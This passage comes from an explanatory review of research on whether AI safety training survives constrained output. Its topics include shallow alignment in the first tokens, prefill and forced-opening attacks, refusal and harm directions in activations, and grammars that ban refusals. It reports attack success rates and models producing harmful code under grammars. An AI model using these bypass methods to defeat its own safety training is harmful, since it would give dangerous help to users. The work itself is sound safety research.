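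Reading first-token probabilities can also be accurate enough for some purposes. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used them to simulate answers to the World Values Survey, and the results closely matched the answers the models chose when asked repeatedly. Both methods counted only choices from the survey's list, so the agreement doesn't show what the models would have written without that list.

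Forced answers work best when the aim is to predict how people would respond. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. The models received a description of a real respondent from Germany or the United States and predicted that person's answer. On three election surveys, a mask that allowed only the listed answers gave the most accurate predictions on average. On a fourth survey, about social change, it was not significantly better than reading first-token probabilities.

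When Ahnert and colleagues reordered or relabelled the options, answers also stayed more consistent with the mask than with first-token probabilities. For the largest models, agreement between the versions was 0.74 with the mask and 0.27 with first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about as high, at 0.76, when the model answered in free text and then matched that text to an option. In this task, it would be a mistake for the model to reply that it has no political opinions, because the question is about another person's opinions.

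## Is safety training concentrated in the first tokens of a reply?

A constraint can ban refusals, and it can also force the model to open its reply with words it would not otherwise have produced. The effect of a forced opening depends on how far into a reply safety training changes the model's behaviour. If it changes behaviour at every position, the model can still refuse after the forced opening, but if it changes only the first few tokens, the model will continue much like one without safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the models of the time mostly had the second problem, which they called shallow safety alignment.

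### The 2024 experiments

Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained versions of small open models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. The safety-trained models refused nearly every request, usually with the same few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

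To find out where training had changed the models, the team measured the KL divergence between trained and base model separately at each position $t$:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Both models read the same request $x$ and the same partial reply $y_{<t}$, and $D_t$ measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. The question about the two strangers shows how this works. With invented probabilities, and only a few possible tokens at each position:

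| Text so far | Next token | Base model | Trained model | $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "I" (can't tell) | 0.10 | 0.97 | 2.10 |
| | "A" | 0.60 | 0.02 | |
| | "B" | 0.30 | 0.01 | |
| "A" | " is" | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.001 |
| | " because" | 0.30 | 0.28 | |

Training has made this model very unlikely to begin a reply with "A". But if a reply does begin with "A", the trained model continues it almost exactly as the base model would.

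Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused to generate harmful answers to the 330 requests, then measured $D_t$ along those answers. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

A model may still be able to switch to a refusal partway through a reply even if divergence is low at later positions. Suppose training raises the chance of starting a refusal from 0.0001 to 0.01 at every position. This adds only about 0.04 to the divergence per token, but the model would have a 63% chance of starting a refusal at least once over 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening of a harmful answer and letting it continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% after an opening of five tokens and to 57.0% after 40. Most of the rise came with the first five tokens,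 as the divergence would suggest, but even after 40 tokens, the model produced nothing that GPT-4 judged harmful in more than 40% of cases.

In the converse test, they gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the share of harmful outputs.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
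| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had evidently learned how refusals continue from pretraining, since text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give the requested instructions. Safety training could therefore reduce harmful replies to a low rate by making a few opening words more probable. But the researchers supplied the opening of the refusal, so the base models never had to recognise which requests were harmful. Because a model that opened every reply this way would be useless, safety training must also teach it which requests to refuse, and this test doesn't measure how that happens.

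Experiments with further training also suggest that safety training is concentrated in the first tokens. After six training updates on harmful examples, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. In a related run, ordinary training on such examples brought the rate to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, and made it much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones, the rate reached only 4.6%.

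### Why would training stop at the opening?

Qi and colleagues offered an informal explanation. People who write example refusals start them at the beginning of the reply, since they have no reason to write half of a harmful answer first. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores replies that the model itself generates. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise what would follow.

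The preference data may contribute too. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the difference between preferred and rejected replies often lies mostly in their early tokens. A model trained on such pairs can learn which reply to prefer without learning much about the later text.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, gave a mathematical account. It starts from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

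$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Lyu and colleagues assume that, from some point on in each reply in safety data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, the model is almost certain of each next token.

Training changes a model little where it already predicts the right token. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, and the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude $1 - p$. If the model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.1, the gradient is 0.9. If it gives a later word of the refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, or 90 times smaller. Most of the learning therefore happens at the opening, even though the training example contains the whole refusal.

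Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the model's parameters $\theta$ would affect its predictions:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Here $C$ is an assumed upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the logits. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, for example, the gradient is below $0.14\,C$. This bound covers the start of training, and extending the result to many updates also requires assuming that the predictions change smoothly, that the gradient of the training loss stays below a fixed limit, and that the learning rate is small enough for the planned number of steps. Under these assumptions, both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (a method that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward function) leave later predictions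 close to those of the base model.

Real models predict the next token with much less certainty than the definition requires. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose and present the measurement as support for only a "soft" version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, $\epsilon$ has to be at least 0.5, so the bound is at least $C$. Any softmax distribution satisfies such a bound, however unpredictable the text, so it is uninformative. The mechanism can still operate, because an average near 0.5 may combine many almost certain tokens with a few open choices. But the theorem describes an idealised model, so the size of the effect in real models has to be measured.

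When the training method is supervised fine-tuning, this argument also does not directly explain the 2024 divergence test. It explains why the later words of a refusal change little, but Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers, which supervised safety data normally leaves out. The model may change little at later positions in those answers simply because training never showed it a harmful answer that turned into a refusal.

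### When the harm is already decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. His analysis covers training that scores whole replies for harm and penalises departure from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is the average of

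$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

over the possible texts before it. The covariance is zero if every available token leads to the same expected harm. Young calls the point after which nothing more can change the harm score the harm horizon, and positions beyond it contribute no gradient at all.

Suppose a model begins half of its replies with "I" and half with "Sure", and only the replies that begin with "Sure" are harmful. The first token then fully determines whether a reply is harmful, so training on the harm score provides no signal for changing later tokens. Now suppose that 10% of the replies that begin with "Sure" change course and end up harmless. The first token then accounts for about 82% of the variance in harm. The remaining 18% depends on later tokens, so training has a signal for changing those too.

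Young concludes that standard training "cannot produce deep alignment", but this conclusion depends on how completely the opening decides the outcome. A model that sometimes recovers from a bad opening has a later horizon and receives some training signal beyond the first tokens. His formula for the trained model's divergence also assumes a weak penalty on harm and in effect gives each position its own parameters. Real models use the same parameters at every position, so an update from the first token can also change later predictions.

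The two accounts lead to different predictions for a refusal that begins "I can't tell" and might continue with "from this description" or "without more information". By Lyu and colleagues' argument, supervised training can still change this wording because it is hard to predict. But the two continuations are equally harmless, so training on Young's harm score would not favor either.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another explanation. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so parameters that affect those tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only through its own term. But this applies to anything a model learns by next-token prediction, so by itself it can't explain why safety training would be shallower than training in mathematics, for example.

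### Is depth enough?

Models can be made to produce harmful output even after they have started to refuse, so position in the reply is not the whole problem. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a short passage from a harmful answer at a random point inside a refusal and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful output in more than 75% of cases.

The team then trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals and another on examples in which a refusal follows 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

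| Further training | Passage at the start, 25 / 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 / 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |

Training on harmful openings helped in both situations, but much less when the passage came in the middle. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with 25-token passages: the rates were 1.3% and 7.1% at the start, and 18.3% and 13.2% inside a refusal. The models had learned to recover from one kind of text better than from another, so a count of how many tokens deep the training reaches doesn't describe what they had learned. (Training on passages inside refusals largely closed the gap, though it is a remedy that also has limits.)

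Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that the underlying problem is a model's tendency to continue in the current direction, which can cause failures anywhere in a reply. The results fit this explanation, but the test also used refusals interrupted by instructions, which the original model would not normally produce and its training data would not normally contain. The failures may therefore partly reflect how badly training generalises to unfamiliar text.

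### From forced openings to full grammars

Shallow alignment is a natural explanation for what happens when a schema fixes the start of a reply. In the library example, the characters `{"answer":"` appear where a refusal would normally begin, and the model has to continue from them, as it would from a prefill.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the openings in the 2024 tests came from harmful answers. They moved the model past the point where it usually refuses and also gave it harmful text to continue. A bracket and a neutral field name only move it past that point, and a model may well treat the start of a free-text field as another chance to refuse. The tests described so far did not include neutral openings, so their figures may overstate the effect of an ordinary schema.

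The start of a reply does seem to matter in its own right. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted harmful replies and inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The only change was that the model was again at the start of a turn, so refusals may depend on how recently the model passed this marker. A forced opening puts some distance between the marker and any refusal. How much a few neutral characters weaken the marker's effect is an open question.

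A prefill fixes only the first tokens of a reply, whereas a grammar can constrain all of them. After a prefill, every token is available again, so a model with deeper safety training can still refuse. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover in this way, and its attack success rate after a five-token harmful opening was 2.8%, down from 42.1%. Under a grammar that contains no refusal, the same model couldn't refuse at any position. If the grammar allows only a closed list of labels, there may be no later tokens in which to recover.

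A grammar can also stop a refusal after its opening. For example, a Python grammar permits `Sorry, I` but bans the next word. The model then produces the opening that safety training made probable, but the reply doesn't become a refusal.

Shallow alignment can help explain the text that replaces the refusal. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to tokens that start a refusal, and the mask bans them all. The mask then causes a divergence of $-\ln 0.03$, or about 3.5, at this step. If the model then starts writing code and gives valid tokens 99% of its probability, each later step adds only about 0.01. The mask would change the model's probabilities greatly at the opening, where safety training had its main effect, and hardly at all afterwards. Lyu and colleagues give program code as a typical example of text that becomes highly predictable, so a model that has started a program should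 be especially likely to continue it.

Researchers could test this by lifting a code grammar after the first few tokens and comparing the results with those from a grammar that stays in force. Similar rates of harmful code would mean that the forced opening causes most of it. If many models instead switched back to prose and refused, the continuing ban on prose would matter more. The malicious-code experiment by Zhang, Lu and Li, described earlier, didn't separate these effects, so its results are compatible with shallow alignment but don't confirm it.

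### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Later work repeated the basic test on newer models. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 100 harmful requests and found that the attack success rate rose with the length of the harmful opening. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a wider range of models with openings up to thousands of tokens long. On one set of requests, a 25-token opening reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

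These figures count refusals, whereas the 2024 figures count harmful outputs. The researchers searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so they would have missed later refusals and harmless continuations that contained no refusal. The rates therefore show that explicit refusals become rare after a harmful opening, but not exactly how often the continuation is harmful.

Reasoning models complicate the idea of a first token, because they write out their thinking before the reply. The start of that thinking matters a good deal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. These models began nearly all of their responses to harmful requests with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. The team forced the thinking to begin with safety-related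 words instead and measured the share of harmful outputs on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

| Forced start of the thinking | Llama-based model, 8B | Qwen-based model, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| One safety-related word | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| An eight-token phrase about safety | 10.5% | 24.6% |

This resembles the 2024 test in which a refusal phrase made base models look safe. A single word had a large effect, and a longer phrase was no better. The intervention has a similar weakness because it applies to every request. With the eight-token phrase, the error rate on XSTest, which checks for mistaken refusals of harmless requests, rose from 5.2% to 22.4% for the Llama-based model and from 13.2% to 38.0% for the Qwen-based one.

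Both models were poorly protected to begin with. Qwen3-8B, a newer reasoning model, produced harmful output for only 5.8% of the StrongReject requests without the phrase and 0.3% with it. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are worded to defeat safety training, the phrase reduced its rate of harmful output from 39.8% to 18.4%. The opening of the thinking therefore still influenced this model, though many harmful outputs remained.

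Models that think before replying can largely settle whether to refuse early in their thinking, although having time to reconsider might be expected to make their safety less dependent on the opening. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) cut off the thinking of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B at various points and sampled eight final replies from each point. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of replies that are refusals. This is 0 when all eight replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a constant 5% of dissenting replies would give 0.19.

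Agreement at one point doesn't rule out a later change, so Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the thinking switched between leaning towards a refusal and towards an answer. They sampled 100 final replies before and after each switch. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the replies sampled before the switch were already of one kind, either refusals or answers. Much of what reads like deliberation therefore came after the outcome was practically fixed.

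Turning thinking on changed the majority result for between 3% and 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. But no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, while the other three models tended to comply more.

The outcome also seems to form before the model has written anything. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would refuse or answer from its internal state at the first thinking token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (50% would be chance). The word itself predicted almost nothing. This differs from the 2024 findings, in which the opening words largely revealed the outcome. It is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that forcing a word can change the outcome, because a forced word can redirect the model even if the same word predicts little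 when the model chooses it freely.

Training can also move the decision point within a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an assessment and then a token that commits them to a decision. The divergence between versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and faded afterwards. Young's account would predict this, since it ties the effect of training to where harm is decided, which need not be the start of the reply. Shallow alignment is thus a common result of how developers have trained models, and other training can produce a different pattern.

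The evidence on commercial models is more limited and somewhat old. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and outside researchers can't repeat the prefill test on newer Claude models, which no longer accept prefills. For structured outputs, the reasoning results suggest a case that none of these studies tested, in which the schema applies only after the thinking. The model may have settled on a refusal before the mask begins, and then have no permitted token to express it.

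## Does the model still recognise a harmful request when it cannot refuse?

If a mask rules out every refusal, the output no longer shows whether the model had any tendency to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, explains that a low refusal rate can mean either that the model's internal representation of harm is damaged or that it is intact but no longer affects the reply. The distinction matters because a damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while an intact one needs its link to the reply repaired.

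Here, a model recognises a harmful request if its internal states differ between harmful and harmless requests and this difference affects its behaviour. A model can recognise a harmful request but have little tendency to refuse it, or have a strong tendency to refuse but be unable to write the refusal.

### What a mask leaves unchanged

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the layer reads and adds to. The model computes its logits from the last layer's activation, and the mask acts on them afterwards:

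$$h_t = F(x, y_{<t}), \qquad s_t = W h_t, \qquad \tilde{s}_t = s_t + m_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the final activation before the model writes token $t$, $W$ is a fixed matrix that converts $h_t$ into logits $s_t$, and $m_t$ is the mask, which is 0 for permitted tokens and $-\infty$ for banned ones. The mask does not appear in the formula for $h_t$, so at the first step a masked model has exactly the same activations as an unmasked one with the same prompt.

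The difference begins with the first token that the mask changes. In the library example, a model that would have written `Perhaps` writes `{"` instead, and computes its next activation from that text. Each later activation then depends on text that the model might never have chosen. The activations for the user's question do not change, because in these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model can still use them when it processes later tokens.

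| | Where researchers can measure it | Direct effect of a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the request as harmful | Activations at the end of the request | None |
| Tending to refuse | Activations just before the reply, or the probability of a refusal before masking | None at the first step |
| Writing a refusal | The output | Makes it impossible if no refusal is valid |

A token mask can't erase the model's recognition of a harmful request if that recognition has already formed while the model reads the prompt. The mask can only lead to text that makes the recognition less influential. But a schema description that comes before the request in the prompt can change the activations for the request itself.

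### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence of an internal tendency to refuse comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests, $\mu$, and for a set of harmless ones, $\nu$, and took the difference:

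$$r = \mu - \nu$$

This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. There is one candidate direction for each combination of a layer and one of several token positions near the end of the prompt, and the researchers chose the one that best controlled refusals when they added or removed it.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. Removing the direction gives $(0, 4)$, which keeps everything except the part that points towards refusal. Adding twice the direction gives $(5, 4)$. Researchers often measure how closely an activation aligns with a direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.6 before the removal and 0 after it.

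The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on behaviour, this is causal evidence that the models use the direction, which a correlation between activations and refusals would not have provided. But the experiment doesn't settle what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and either could make a model refuse.

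Later work has questioned whether there is only one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons, for lack of ability and because a request was unclear. The directions differed, although those for safety refusals were relatively close to one another. Adding any of them had much the same effect, with refusals of harmless requests increasing alongside refusals of harmful ones. Removing directions left parts of the refusal mechanism in place.

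These results weaken the claim that a single direction controls refusal, but not the finding that activations control it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) extends that finding to Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, which most language models use to combine information from different tokens. A refusal direction taken from an attention-based model and rotated to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations still controlled its refusals.

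### Is harm represented separately from refusal?

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that models usually refuse with harmless ones that they usually answer, so harm and refusal nearly always occurred together. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

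At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were on average closer to those for other harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. At the last of the markers that follow the request, just before the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that the activations reflect harm at the end of the request and the decision to refuse a few tokens later, but so far the evidence is only correlational.

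Without the markers, the models also refused fewer harmful requests. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 to 17 percentage points. An ordinary schema leaves these markers in place, so a tendency to refuse can still form before masking begins.

To test causation, Zhao and colleagues computed one direction for harm and another for refusal. In Llama 3, adding the harm direction to harmless requests caused refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. Because both directions can produce refusals, this test alone doesn't distinguish them.

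The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct answer was "No". Adding the harm direction switched the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These differences would be hard to explain if the two directions represented the same thing.

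Because of this separation, a model can represent a request as harmful and still help. Zhao and colleagues tested how often this happens by using the harm signal alone to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. The table shows the share it classified correctly.

| Type of request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted as written | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
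| Harmful, reworded to persuade | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful, inside an attack template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Harmful, with an optimised string added | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless, refused by mistake | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

The results for Llama 2 support the idea that the model still recognises harmful requests in most cases. Of the plainly worded requests that the two newer models accepted, the signal marked only slightly more than half as harmful. A model may accept some requests because it doesn't represent them as harmful. The classification threshold may also have been poorly placed, since the researchers set it at zero without tuning.

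Constraints are different, because a mask can make a model help with requests it would otherwise have refused. The harm signal at the end of such a request is probably strong, and the mask doesn't change it. It is uncertain whether the signal still influences the tokens the model writes later.

A signal can persist in a model without determining its reply. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to accept such requests, but the harm signal hardly changed. They report a similar result for the refusal signal, which is surprising if that signal determines whether a model refuses.

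Both signals come from activations in the prompt. *HARC* (2026) also computed directions for harm and refusal from tokens in the reply, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, the two directions differed most in the late layers. *HARC* proposes that a model may still recognise harm while it writes its reply, even after refusal has been suppressed. This hypothesis concerns attacks through the prompt, but a token mask would be a natural way to test it.

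### When the prompt demands a single letter

The closest study to constrained output is Epifantsev and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to reply with only a letter made it answer questions that it usually refused when they were open-ended. The team also examined the model's internals to find out why.

A tuned lens translates the activation at each layer into the next-token prediction it would lead to. When the question was open-ended, the lens showed the probability of the refusal token "I" rising gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice form, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while that of "I" stayed near zero at every layer. The curves looked the same for questions the model usually refused in open-ended form and for those it never refused.

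The activations also moved away from the refusal direction. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity was:

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests | about 0.34 |
| Usually refused questions, open form | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice form | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold reduction. The change is larger when measured against the level for harmless requests, since at least nine tenths of the excess over that level disappeared. The model therefore showed almost no tendency to refuse in this format, so it was not about to write a refusal that the format then blocked.

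To test causation, the team disabled the ten attention heads (components that bring information from other tokens into the current activation) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the model gave "I" a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without requiring a letter, so these heads can explain only a small part of the suppression.

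Qwen3-8B still produced the letter under the same intervention, and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero. The change in its similarity to the refusal direction was also weak, and the sample contained only 67 refused questions. The evidence for the internal explanation therefore comes mainly from one model.

The study measured refusal, not whether the model recognised harm, so Llama 3.1 may still have represented the multiple-choice questions as hazardous. Zhao and colleagues warn against equating refusal with recognition of harm when activations come from the end of the prompt, where accepted harmful requests may resemble harmless ones simply because the model accepts both. The same caution applies to Xie and colleagues' finding that attack prompts moved a model's activations away from the refusal direction.

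Epifantsev and colleagues also used the prompt rather than a mask to demand the letter, so the instruction could weaken the tendency to refuse before the model wrote anything. A mask alone would leave that tendency unchanged at the first step and then block the refusal. Developers often combine a format instruction with a mask, and the instruction may then suppress a refusal that the mask would otherwise have blocked.

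### GPT-5's do-nothing programs

What a model writes under a constraint may also indicate whether it recognises harm. In the malicious-code experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could write only valid code, and often responded with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. This looks like another form of refusal, because a model that had lost all its safety training would probably have written the requested program.

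The models may have written `pass` for simpler reasons, though. Programmers use it as a placeholder for code they have not written yet, so it is common in training data. A model that can't write the sentence it otherwise would may write the shortest familiar program that fits the grammar, whatever the request. *The Format Tax* found that GPT-5.4 nano often wrote placeholders even for harmless math problems when a mask forced it to answer in XML. Some of the malicious requests may also have been too vague or difficult for the models to carry out.

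These explanations can overlap. A model may write an empty placeholder program because the mask has blocked its refusal. That output would then depend on the model's tendency to refuse, but not on any plan to avoid writing harmful code.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a grammar that did not permit `pass`. On the RMCBench requests, the attack success rate rose from 55.5% to 70.3% for GPT-5 and from 53.5% to 63.8% for GPT-5-mini. The share of GPT-5's outputs that the judge did not rate harmful fell by a third, from 44.5% to 29.7%. Some of the apparent safety therefore depended on `pass`, which suggests a habit more than a general ability to find harmless code. But `pass` can't explain all of it, because two thirds of that share remained. Those outputs might be harmless by design, or they might be failed attempts at harmful code.

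The do-nothing programs are suggestive evidence that some safety behaviour survives a code grammar. Zhang and colleagues noticed them by examining individual cases and give no count. A comparison with harmless requests would be more informative than a count alone. Suppose the same models, under the same grammar, wrote `pass` for 40% of malicious requests but only 1% of harmless requests of similar length and difficulty. The placeholder explanation would then be much less plausible. If the shares were similar, the do-nothing programs would be of little use as evidence about safety.

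### Reasoning before a constrained answer

If a system applies the grammar only after free reasoning, the model can first write that the request is harmful, and that text can influence the constrained answer. Suppose that without reasoning, a model gives valid harmful programs a total probability of 0.02 and valid harmless ones 0.01. If we ignore the distortion from masking one token at a time, the model produces a harmful program 67% of the time under a code grammar. If reasoning that ends in a decision to decline changes these probabilities to 0.001 and 0.009, the figure falls to 10%, even though the model still cannot refuse in prose.

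Reasoning can lead to a harmless output only if the format allows one. It can't add a label for declining to a closed list that lacks one.

There is some indirect evidence that a model that reasons before giving a constrained answer would still recognise a harmful request. In the study of thinking and safety by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, a model's state at the start of its thinking often predicted whether it would refuse. The reasoning may therefore record a decision the model has already made. Writing that decision down could still help, because written text can influence the constrained answer more directly than an activation many tokens back. But the study also found that thinking did not reliably make models better at choosing what to refuse.

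Ri and colleagues did not use a mask, and Epifantsev and colleagues turned thinking off. The malicious-code experiment included models that can reason before they answer, but it did not compare the same model with and without free reasoning. GPT-5 might have written empty programs because it reasoned first. But GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and a code grammar raised its attack success rate to about 65% on both benchmarks. The two models are hard to compare because they differ in training and ran on different providers' systems, which may apply a grammar to different parts of the output.

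A cleaner test would record a model's reasoning about a request once, then generate many final answers from it, some with a mask and some without. It would also generate masked answers with no reasoning. If the reasoning concluded that the model should decline, and masked answers were harmless more often with that reasoning than with none, the unconstrained reasoning would have made the masked answers safer.

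### Measuring activations under a mask

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Circuit Breakers, a defence that suppresses harmful internal states, did not eliminate harmful output under constraints. This finding is about what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether their activations still registered the harm. No published experiment appears to have measured harm and refusal signals inside a model while a mask is applied, so this section's question can only be answered indirectly.

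Researchers could run such an experiment on an open model by giving it malicious coding requests and harmless ones matched for length and difficulty, under four conditions: no constraint, a format instruction alone, a code grammar alone, and both. At every token, they would record the harm signal, the refusal signal, and the probability of starting a refusal before the mask is applied. That probability is easy to obtain because the program has the logits before it applies the mask.

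The pattern after the first few forced tokens would indicate what the constraint does:

| Harm signal | Tendency to refuse | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | The mask keeps blocking a refusal that the model would otherwise write |
| Stays high | Falls | The forced text weakens the refusal but leaves the recognition of harm |
| Falls | Falls | The forced text also weakens the recognition |

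A high signal would still be only correlational evidence. To test whether the model uses the signal, the researchers could remove the harm direction during masked generation. If the model then wrote fewer empty or harmless programs for malicious requests, and removing a random direction had no such effect, the recognition of harm must have been helping to produce them. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests should make a capable model write more empty programs.

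The main difficulty is that a direction computed from prose may not represent the same thing in code. Epifantsev and colleagues cite work by Devbunova (2026) in which simple classifiers of a model's activations mostly detected the prompt's format instead of the intended property. A harm signal that falls when the model begins a program might therefore reflect only the change from prose to code. Comparing against the harmless requests would help correct for this, since they involve the same change. Researchers could also recompute the directions from harmful and harmless programs.

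Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't provide access to its activations. They would have to rely on its behaviour instead, such as how often it writes `pass` for malicious and for harmless requests.

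## Can training make safe behaviour survive a constraint?

Training can't restore a refusal that a mask blocks, but it can change what the model writes instead. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the malicious-code experiment, developed CodeShield, a training method that teaches a model to answer a malicious coding request with a refusal when it can write prose, and with harmless, unrelated code when it can write only code.

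### A second choice behind the refusal

CodeShield trains the model to rank three kinds of reply to a malicious request:

$$y_{\text{refusal}} \succ y_{\text{harmless code}} \succ y_{\text{harmful code}}$$

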